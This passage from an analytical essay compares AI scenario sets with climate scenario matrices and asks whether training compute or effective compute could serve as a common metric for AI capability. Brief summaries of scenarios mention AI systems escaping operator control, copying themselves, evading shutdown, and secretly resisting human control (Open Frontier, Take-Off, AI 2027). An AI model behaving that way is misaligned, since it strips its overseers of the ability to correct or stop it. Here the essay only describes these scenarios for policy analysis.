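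We can therefore infer less from an empty cell here than in the climate matrix, where modelers had at least tried to fill it. A combination missing from the British set may be incoherent, or it may have been rejected in a vote.

The office's scenarios leave out any new intervention by the UK government, just as the SSPs leave out new climate policy, but they allow other governments to act. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government, while China nationalizes its AI sector. The set is therefore a no-policy baseline only for the UK.

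### Equal capability, unequal security

Slow Burn and Open Frontier come closest to being two cells in the same row, because the office describes their AI in almost identical words. In both scenarios, AI writes nearly all code, beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, and handles well-defined jobs like a competent assistant. It is poor at open-ended work, and people still have to step in from time to time.

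Yet Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier 2. In Slow Burn, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails, but defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, states and criminals launch frequent attacks, and some AI systems have escaped their operators' control, run vast numbers of copies of themselves and evaded shutdown.

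Most of the difference comes from who has the technology. The capability score covers only the most capable general-purpose systems. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with those systems. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can easily monitor what they do. An analyst who reused Slow Burn's security risk estimates for Open Frontier because the two have the same capability score would be badly wrong.

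This looks like a failure of sufficiency, though forcing alone never determined harm to people either. It is harder to decide whether the lag between the best AI and the best freely available AI belongs in the row or the column. Companies and governments decide whether to release a model, which makes the lag look like part of society. But the lag also depends on how cheaply a competitor can reproduce last year's best system, which is a technical matter. The office counts the lag under distribution, but another author could reasonably count it under capability.

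Some of what the office presents as a difference in security may also be a difference in capability. In an annex, the office says that AI in this trajectory completes cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. In Open Frontier, it automates cyber campaigns lasting weeks. The two statements are compatible if a campaign is a string of shorter tasks, but the office doesn't say so.

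The reasons for the slowdown differ as well. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short and existing designs reach their limits. In Open Frontier, conflict between countries disrupts the supply of chips. Societies cause radiative forcing too, so a social cause isn't a problem in itself, but this one is because the conflict also raises international tension directly. If a data shortage caused the slowdown instead, the capability score could stay at 1 while the cooperation score improved.

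The pair in the middle trajectory, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, shows a similar pattern for jobs. Both score 3 for capability, again with nearly the same description. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth but reaches the level of a recession in Transformation Economy, where only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work. Law and custom explain part of the difference, because they keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth. Cost explains another part, since scarce computing power limits automation in Augmented Growth, whereas in Transformation Economy an AI worker is much cheaper than a person doing the same job. The timing also differs slightly, as Transformation Economy has this level of AI from 2029 and Augmented Growth has it "by 2030".

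The capability score leaves out the cost of running the AI, which an economist would want to know before estimating how many jobs it replaces. Labor displacement is higher in Open Frontier (3) than in Augmented Growth (2), although the AI in Open Frontier is less capable.

### What a score of 1 means

Scores of 1 and 5 mark the lower and upper ends of what the office currently considers plausible for 2030. It expects even systems with a capability score of 1 to be substantially more capable than those of 2026. An adoption score of 1 likewise still means widespread use.

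This suits officials who need a range of futures to plan for. It is less suitable as a common metric, because the scale will shift each time the office updates the set. A capability score of 3 in this set could describe a very different machine from a 3 in its successor. Radiative forcing has a fixed starting point, usually 1750, so 4.5 W/m² in a 2013 paper can be compared directly with 4.5 W/m² in a 2026 paper.

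The comparison with people is more stable, since people change slowly, but the standard changes from one trajectory to the next. The middle trajectory uses both "most humans" and an "average human", and the highest uses experts. The trajectories are clearly in order, but nobody could say whether the step from the lowest to the middle is as large as the step from the middle to the highest, as the scores of 1, 3 and 5 suggest.

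No economic or security model takes "capability 3" as an input. The scores help readers compare the scenarios, but a modeler would have to turn the description behind each score into numbers, and two modelers would probably choose different numbers.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care avoided the problem when it adapted the set for its planning. It assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, treating all three as worlds with advanced AI. It varied access, security, adoption and international cooperation instead. The department wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI and who would profit from it, and the difference between a 3 and a 5 apparently mattered less for that purpose.

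### One story at the top

Take-Off is the only scenario in the highest trajectory. Its AI has learned to resist human control and hides this, while the United States and China are in an arms race and dismiss the warnings. Security and cooperation both score 1. No other scenario has equally capable AI without the race, so readers cannot tell how much of the danger comes from the AI's capability and how much from the race.

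The top row of the climate matrix had the same gap because the other societies did not emit enough to reach that level of forcing. The office, by contrast, does not argue that very capable AI rules out cooperation. It even suggests that officials consider, as an exercise, what would happen if countries unexpectedly agreed on safety standards. A user could write a cooperative version of Take-Off from that exercise, which would be the most useful addition to the set for anyone interested in treaties.

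The set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because such AI is more reliable and people trust it more. The office concedes that law, culture or restricted access could prevent wider adoption, and that fewer workers would then lose their jobs.

Some forecasters expect roughly that outcome. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the American research organization RAND, review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked it. They identify a group they call economic skeptics, who may accept that AGI will come soon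 but think that regulation, slow-moving companies and public opposition will delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a separate dimension of disagreement, and these skeptics would need their own column in a matrix. The British set has no scenario that fits their view with a capability score above 1.

### Four speeds of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four courses that AI could take, using evidence up to October 2025. It grades each course on nine abilities, from language to robotics. It also estimates the longest task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

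| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Longest software task |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like 2025, needing detailed prompts and frequent checking | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks lasting hours or days | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Carries out month-long professional projects on a computer, under broad human direction | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | More than a month |

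The days in the last column are 24-hour days, not working days. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which is just over 30 days of 24 hours. For someone who works 40 hours a week, their 24 days are therefore 576 hours of work, or over 14 weeks, and their two days are 48 hours, or more than a week.

The estimates extrapolate from 2025, when the longest software task AI could complete was 137 minutes long and that length had been doubling about every seven months. Eight more doublings, enough to reach the middle of 2030, give 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24 days. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each comes 10% faster. Progress Stalls assumes one more doubling and no further growth.

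Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speedup per doubling relatively arbitrary. They show that the AI in the Progress Accelerates trajectory would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. The trajectory's name fits either date, so a modeler would need the numbers behind it.

The descriptions include little about society. Hobbs and colleagues list regulation, investment, adoption and public opinion as influences on AI progress, but they do not build separate scenarios around them. Each trajectory has a short account of how it might arise, which is compatible with quite different societies. Progress could stall because investment collapses or the public turns against AI, or for technical reasons while investors and the public remain enthusiastic. Rapid progress could come with wide adoption or with falling public acceptance.

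Hobbs and colleagues assert in a sentence or two that each trajectory can be reached by many routes, without the kind of evidence that van Vuuren and colleagues had for radiative forcing. Some combinations of social conditions and technical progress may not last. For instance, an unenthusiastic public may buy less AI, leaving developers with less money for the next model.

The trajectories also have variants, because AI could improve unevenly. In one variant of Progress Continues, AI reasons well but can't retain what it learns on the job. In another, it excels at computer work but is nearly useless in the physical world. Using this second variant instead of the main trajectory would change the results of a model of warehouses but have little effect on those of a model of office work.

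*AI Scenarios for Europe*, from the German research organization appliedAI Institute, takes a similar approach over a shorter period. It projects AI capabilities over 36 months at three speeds of progress. The institute says that these are not full scenarios, since capability is only one of the factors that will shape the future.

### Which of the four has already failed?

The Progress Stalls scenario was out of date before the OECD published it in February 2026. One more doubling from 137 minutes is about four and a half hours. Sarma and colleagues report that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had already estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The Government Office for Science gives METR's figure for February 2026 as 12 hours.

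Twelve hours is ahead of all four trajectories. Counting from October 2025, Progress Continues would reach that level in early 2027, and Progress Accelerates only about a month sooner. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its collection of tasks in the meantime. It is also limited to software, one of the fields in which AI is strongest, and is of little use for judging progress in robots.

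Progress Slows may have failed as well. Its level for 2030 is 48-hour software tasks, so AI would have to complete tasks of that length to reach it in 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its task collection has too few long tasks. The Government Office for Science mentions early signs that AI could soon manage tasks lasting weeks. If so, AI will have passed the scenario's 2030 level years early, at least for software.

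AI progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described. They anticipated this kind of change, noting that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. A trajectory named for its speed has to be recalculated whenever its starting point changes. The new climate scenarios have names that are no more precise, but each has a fixed, published table of emissions.

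### A row that two sets share

The three British trajectories closely resemble the OECD's top three. Both documents use almost the same words to describe robots handling complex tasks in changing real-world environments, and to describe how well AI remembers people and maintains relationships. The British office also thanks Hobbs as one of its outside experts. The office probably took much of its technical description from the OECD and added a description of society.

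If so, this is a small example of how a shared row could be used. One group described the technology, and another worked out what several different societies might do with it. The office encourages more of this by printing its trajectories in an annex for departments that want to write their own stories.

The annex doesn't fully separate technical progress from social conditions. In its middle trajectory, AI makes so few errors that it has gained people's trust, and in its highest, researchers discover hundreds of new drugs. Trust and drug discovery depend on society as well as on AI. Someone who wanted to combine the middle trajectory with a suspicious public would first have to edit that trajectory's row.

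### Stories that cannot be taken apart

Other scenario designs have no technical axis. One method turns every uncertainty into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether the American lead over China is less than a year, or whether the major powers have signed a binding treaty. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and the scenario builders discard most of them by judgment. They might rule out an arms race in a world where AI hasn't automated AI research, reasoning that governments would see too little at stake.

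Scenario builders may also leave out a plausible future because they judge it uninteresting. For example, a future with powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale would give policymakers little to prepare for. Omitting it makes sense in a short list of warnings but not in a matrix, because a modeler could not tell whether a missing combination was impossible or just uninteresting. The remaining scenarios also can't be ordered into rows, since a world with automated research and no treaty is neither above nor below a world with a treaty and no automated research.

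A single connected story is even harder to divide. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025). Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that AGI will come soon through larger training runs and AI that helps with AI research. In the story, rivalry with China pushes an American company to hand more of its research over to AI, and the faster progress intensifies the rivalry. The story has two endings, depending on whether the company slows down when its best system appears to be working against it. *AI 2040: Plan A* is also a connected story in which policy and technology drive each other.

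The technical trajectory in *AI 2027* depends partly on what governments and companies do about AI along the way. This is useful to someone who wants to see how a crisis might unfold, but it violates the condition of weak feedback. If an economist combined the trajectory with a world at peace, the reasons for its speed would be missing.

The British scenarios contain some of this feedback too. In Take-Off, AI improves quickly because AI does much of the research, and the arms race speeds up adoption. Capability is still connected to the rest of the scenario, even though the text describing it is printed in a separate annex.

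### Putting AI into the climate scenarios

In a commentary in *One Earth*, Carlsen and colleagues (2024) ask climate researchers to include AI in the SSPs, rather than proposing a similar framework for AI scenarios. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's summary, they argue that AI could affect every driver in these pathways and might quickly make the current versions obsolete.

This is a sensible request for climate research, since AI will probably change economic growth, technology and institutions before 2100. But a pathway that includes those changes could not serve as a column in an AI matrix, because AI would appear twice, in the row as the level of technical progress and in the column as part of the society's growth. To use the SSPs as ready-made societies for AI scenarios, researchers would first have to remove AI's effects, which may be difficult if the growth figures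 already assume rapid technical change.

### Capability, use and consequences

Sarma and colleagues separate technology from society more clearly than any of the scenario sets do, though they do not propose a matrix. They distinguish between when an AI system with a given ability first exists, when many people use it, and when it begins to measurably change productivity, jobs or national security.

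The gap between a technical advance and its economic effects can last decades. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

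Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on past delays between a technology's development and its adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and very capable AI might help speed up its own adoption. It seems safe to assume the order of events, but each scenario has to specify the time between them. In a matrix, each row would therefore have to cover only what AI can do, and the columns would have to cover how quickly people put it to use.

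The British and OECD sets order their trajectories by AI ability, which most readers care about but which is hard to express in one number. Sarma and colleagues mention training compute as an alternative that outsiders can observe more easily. They give it only a supporting role because the same amount of compute can produce AI of different ability, companies can aim to stay just below a compute threshold, and many compute figures are secret.

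## Could training compute serve as the common metric?

Of the four candidates, training compute is the closest to a physical quantity, since an arithmetic operation is the same in every country and every year. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against the developer's chips and electricity use. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider it the best available proxy for a model's ability before release. They wrote their study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, for the European Commission's research center, but it does not represent the Commission's views.

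Compute is also easy to connect to an economic model, because it depends on money, chips and power. A scenario that specifies investment, chip production and electricity supply comes close to specifying a path for training compute. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute used to train the most advanced models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. The cost of that compute rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024.

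The best argument for training compute is that it has predicted models' abilities. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. As developers increased parameters, data and compute together, prediction errors fell along a smooth curve, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower prediction error have also had better average results across many tests, though Erben and colleagues warn that compute is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. Hobbs and colleagues add that scaling laws are trends in past data that theory only partly explains.

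### Counting the operations

For a language model, one short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words or parts of words in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

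Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which allows for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 67 days to carry out 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable for a quantity that quadruples in a year.

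### Two lines in the law

Legislators already use training compute as a marker of a model's capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the threshold as in force in September 2026.

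California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of its obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

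Neither law treats compute as a measure of risk. In the EU, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. The Commission must also update the threshold as technology develops. California's law presumes nothing about what a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can do. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill excludes models below that threshold, and a state department will recommend changes to the bill's scope every year.

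The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is already becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

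Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. They advise against using it to track a particular level of ability over time, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve. A regulator can respond by moving the threshold, but that wouldn't work for a scenario matrix, whose rows have to mean the same thing in 2040 as in 2026.

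### One developer, one budget, two very different models

Sufficiency requires models with equal training compute to have roughly equal effects, and the best recent evidence is against it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. Their regression has this form, where y is the score as a fraction:

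ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The compute coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers each developer's own methods, and the remainder covers what is specific to one model. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models.

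Mertens and colleagues also converted the remainder into compute. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period. Suppose one company trains two such models in the same period with the same compute. If the less efficient model scores 35%, the formula predicts a score of about 66% for the other. Among the climate agents that Hansen and colleagues studied, efficacies differed by a factor of only about 2.5.

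Compute works much better as a metric at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models at the start and end of the period, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30% to 85%. The growth in compute was enough to account for the whole gain. Differences in efficiency matter less when compute varies this much, so a matrix could perhaps use rows a thousandfold apart in compute. But at recent growth rates, moving from one row to the next would take nearly five years, so the rows would be too coarse for most planning.

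This result relies partly on outside estimates of the compute figures for GPT-4.5 and several other proprietary models, although scaling remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues dropped those models. The result also doesn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, because the researchers had no data on the compute used in those steps. Reasoning models have since become central to AI progress.

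### Ability that the total leaves out

Better algorithms are the most familiar reason ability changes at fixed training compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period they studied. Three other causes are harder to express as a steady rate of improvement.

One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, an older way of refining a model after its main training, used only about 1% as much compute as the main training of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used roughly 20% of its compute after the main training. That adds a quarter to the compute of the main training,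 which would raise a score of 50% to only about 52% under the regression above. Erben and colleagues describe the actual gains in reasoning as disproportionately large, but note that they come from a single model.

OpenAI's models show how hard it has become for outsiders to separate these effects. In figures collected by Hobbs and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly on a mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. At an 80% success rate, it could complete coding tasks that take a person 26 minutes, compared with two minutes for GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into GPT-5, and its price suggests that it may not be much larger than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 probably was much larger, and it cost 15 times as much per token of output as GPT-4o. It did better on a range of tests, but users comparing answers did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o.

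Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, also breaks the link between a deployed model's ability and the original training run, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute that the main developers needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Much of that fall is only apparent, because the Minitron figure leaves out the compute used to train an earlier model. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The original had learned from 8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300 times the figure for Minitron and more than Flan UL2 used.

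Finally, training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses while answering. This inference compute is about two operations per parameter for each token the model produces. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. Making 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each takes 10,000 times as much, but the model's training compute is still 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

How much the extra attempts help depends on the model and the task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that more inference could make a model below a legal threshold as capable as one above it, but that many techniques stop helping at some point. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference.

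### What became of the 2024 dispute

In 2024, before reasoning models were common, Hooker criticized compute thresholds, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was unstable, that small models often beat larger ones, and that thresholds ignored techniques applied after training. Heim and Koessler defended compute that same year as an easy initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

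The later evidence partly supports both positions. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which supports using compute to filter for the most advanced models. Below the frontier, they found the wide differences in efficiency that Hooker had emphasized. Ansari goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability empirically false even at the frontier. But his objection concerns inference and the software that turns a model into an agent, while Mertens and colleagues' regression covers models without step-by-step reasoning, so the two claims conflict less than they appear to. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

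Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, reply to Hooker point by point. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it anyway, and if algorithms improve, officials can adjust the threshold. These replies are a good defense of compute as a filter, which only has to sort models well enough for someone to examine them further. They don't support using compute as a common metric, because an economist who borrows results from another scenario has no official to correct the misclassified cases.

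### The other four conditions

Training compute seems to pass the test of additivity, since operations from different stages of training can be summed, but it is hard to decide which operations to include. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP searching for each move and about 10¹¹ learning from it. Its total is more than 500 times larger if the search counts. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the games were specific to that program, but would leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data that other developers could reuse. A recital in the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count.

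Even an agreed total of training compute would measure the amount of computation used rather than its effect. Adding a ton of methane to a ton of carbon dioxide gives a poor guide to warming unless both are first converted into forcing. Nobody makes a comparable conversion before adding the FLOP used in the main training to those used in reinforcement learning.

Different societies can reach the same training compute, at least at moderate levels. A company, an alliance of governments or a state monopoly could each buy the chips. Fewer societies could reach the top of the range. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's is possible by 2030, but it might draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with around 20 for all data centers in the United States today. A poor or fragmented world would struggle to supply that much power. Climate scenarios have a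 similar limit, since only SSP5 could reach 8.5 W/m².

Feedback is a more serious problem, because the way a society receives AI soon affects how much compute developers buy. They pay for the next training run with revenue from the last model or with money from investors who hope for returns. Regulation also affects compute use, and Erben and colleagues expect regulatory thresholds to push developers toward techniques that need less of it. An AI company can revise its plans between one model and the next, faster than a whole economy can change course.

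Scaling laws use training compute to forecast a model's prediction error and test scores, but an economist studying wages or a security analyst studying cyberattacks still has to work out how those measures relate to the outcome.

### How many copies can run

Training compute measures the computation used to train one model. It doesn't measure how many copies people can run, which depends on the world's installed stock of AI chips. Training compute is also counted in operations, while the capacity of that stock is measured in operations per second.

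The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, could run about 100,000 copies of it at once. This assumes that each copy writes 20 tokens per second, which requires 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per second, and that the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed. A society with ten times as many chips could run a million copies. The model's training compute would be the same, but the effects on employment or cybercrime could be very different.

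The stock of chips is also growing, but more slowly than training runs. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so they have been taking up a growing share of the available hardware, which can't go on indefinitely. A scenario that continues only one of these trends will eventually include a training run too large for the available chips, or chips whose use it doesn't explain.

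*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, with cloud companies tracking inference. The total would then include the compute used by running copies of the model, but a million requests for recipes would count the same as one long attempt to break into a bank if both used the same number of operations.

### Closer to emissions than to forcing

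Training compute belongs near the start of the climate chain from emissions to concentrations to forcing. Like emissions, it results from economic activity and measures an input rather than its effects. The installed stock of chips is more like a concentration, since it grows with yearly production and shrinks as old chips fail or are retired. Neither is equivalent to forcing, which for AI would have to reflect both what the systems can do and how many of them are running.

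Training compute was a fair guide to AI ability as long as larger training runs drove most progress, much as carbon dioxide accounts for most radiative forcing. Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference now contribute too much to treat as minor factors.

The 2026 climate scenarios can start from emissions because modelers have tested methods for converting emissions into forcing. AI scenarios could likewise start from one path for training compute and another for the stock of chips. Researchers could then reuse estimates of spending and electricity demand for any society that follows the same paths. But to reuse estimates of job losses or cyberattacks, they would need a reliable way to convert compute into AI ability that holds across those societies.

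## Does adjusting compute for better algorithms solve the problem?

The usual way to convert compute into AI ability is to adjust it for better algorithms. Researchers call the result effective compute:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a fixed result since a reference year. Suppose a 2026 method needs a tenth of the compute that a 2023 method needed for the same test score. With 2023 as the reference year, A is 10, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 counts as 10²⁷ FLOP. A usually also includes the effect of better training data.

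### Converting algorithms and converting gases

Climate researchers do something similar when they express a mixture of gases as a CO₂ equivalent, the concentration of carbon dioxide that would cause the same forcing.

| Step | CO₂ equivalent | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the inputs | 530 ppm of CO₂, plus other gases and aerosols | 10²⁶ FLOP, used with 2026 algorithms |
| Convert them | Physics gives a forcing of 3.4 W/m² for the CO₂ and 1.1 for the rest | Tests show that 2023 algorithms need 10 times the compute for the same score |
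| Combine them | 3.4 + 1.1 = 4.5 W/m² | 10²⁶ × 10 |
| State the total in the reference unit | 650 ppm of CO₂ | 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 algorithms |

The two methods differ most in how they convert the inputs. Researchers can calculate a gas's forcing from the way it absorbs radiation, before any climate model computes the warming. They can then test whether equal forcing leads to equal warming, as Hansen and colleagues did when they measured efficacies. Researchers can't measure any comparable property of an algorithm without training a model. They calculate A from test scores, which are close to the outcome that effective compute is supposed to predict. If they measure A separately for two models, equal effective compute guarantees equal scores on that test, so they have to use other outcomes to check whether the metric works.

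Converting emissions to CO₂ equivalents also requires choosing a time period. A ton of methane counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over 20 years, because methane breaks down much faster. Climate reports usually specify the period. Forecasts that use effective compute often don't state the reference algorithm and test they chose, though the measure requires both.

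### A unit for forecasting

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used compute as a common unit for predicting transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would lower that requirement and cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise the compute available. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the forecast, describes the combined trend as roughly constant growth in "effective FLOPs".

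Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which now looks too late, partly because she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Her main source for gradual progress was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. Later estimates of the halving time for language models were about eight months.

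Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model is an economic model that includes effective compute. In it, as the effective compute of the largest training run grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, including AI research, which speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. Effective compute therefore does well on one of the five conditions, since some models take it as input and calculate economic results.

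Modelers have recently become more cautious about adjusting compute for better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how AI capability responds to better algorithms by assuming that it depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. They note that this works only if better algorithms help equally at every scale, and they cite evidence that the gains vary with scale. They also treat compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers as separate quantities.

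*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research labor that AI can supply on a fixed stock of chips. It treats capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, as a separate variable. Using a single variable would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace any leading researcher, which Tadepalli considers implausible. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of research tasks, even unlimited effective compute raises research capacity only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

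*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "effective compute" in a third sense. It multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to get growth of about tenfold a year, for whole fleets of chips rather than a single training run. Scenario designers who labeled their rows by effective compute would first have to specify which quantity they meant.

### The same total in two different futures

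By the rates Hobbs and colleagues cite, compute for the largest training runs has grown a little more than fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a fixed result has halved about every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.83-fold, a year. If both rates continue, effective compute for the largest runs will grow about 4 × 2.83 = 11.3-fold a year, or about 1,450-fold in three years.

Many other combinations give the same total. In one future, More Chips, both trends continue, so compute grows 64-fold in three years and algorithms improve 22.6-fold. In another, Better Algorithms, compute only doubles each year, growing 8-fold over the same period, while algorithms improve 181-fold. Algorithms would then have to improve 5.7-fold a year, near the top of the range of 2 to 6 given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

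| Growth over three years | More Chips | Better Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 64× | 8× |
| Algorithmic factor (A) | 22.6× | 181× |
| Effective compute (E) | 1,450× | 1,450× |
| Power drawn by the largest training run | 12× | 1.5× |
| Cost of its compute | 22× | 2.7× |

The last two rows extend trends that Hobbs and colleagues report, in which power grew 2.3-fold and cost 2.8-fold a year. Extending them this way means assuming that chips become cheaper and more energy-efficient at the same pace in both futures.

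If the largest training run costs $100 million at the start, the largest run three years later costs about $2.2 billion in More Chips and $270 million in Better Algorithms. Many more companies and governments could afford the smaller sum. Whether they could compete would also depend on how well the leading developer keeps its methods secret, and effective compute doesn't measure that either.

The two futures also differ in how many copies of a model can run. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows in line with training compute, and developers divide extra training compute equally between larger models and more data. A model's size then grows with the square root of its training compute. In More Chips, the stock is 64 times as large and each copy needs 8 times as much computation, so 8 times as many copies can run. In Better Algorithms, the stock is 8 times as large and each copy needs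 2.8 times as much computation, so only 2.8 times as many copies can run. But if both futures had the same stock of chips, Better Algorithms could run more copies because its models are smaller, so effective compute doesn't determine which future has more AI workers.

Adjusted compute is therefore not sufficient to determine energy use, the number of copies or competition. Radiative forcing also leaves out some differences, such as local air pollution, but the information missing from adjusted compute matters more. An economist estimating job losses needs to know how many copies can run, and a security analyst needs to know who can train a dangerous model. Both would need separate values for C and A.

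### How researchers estimate A

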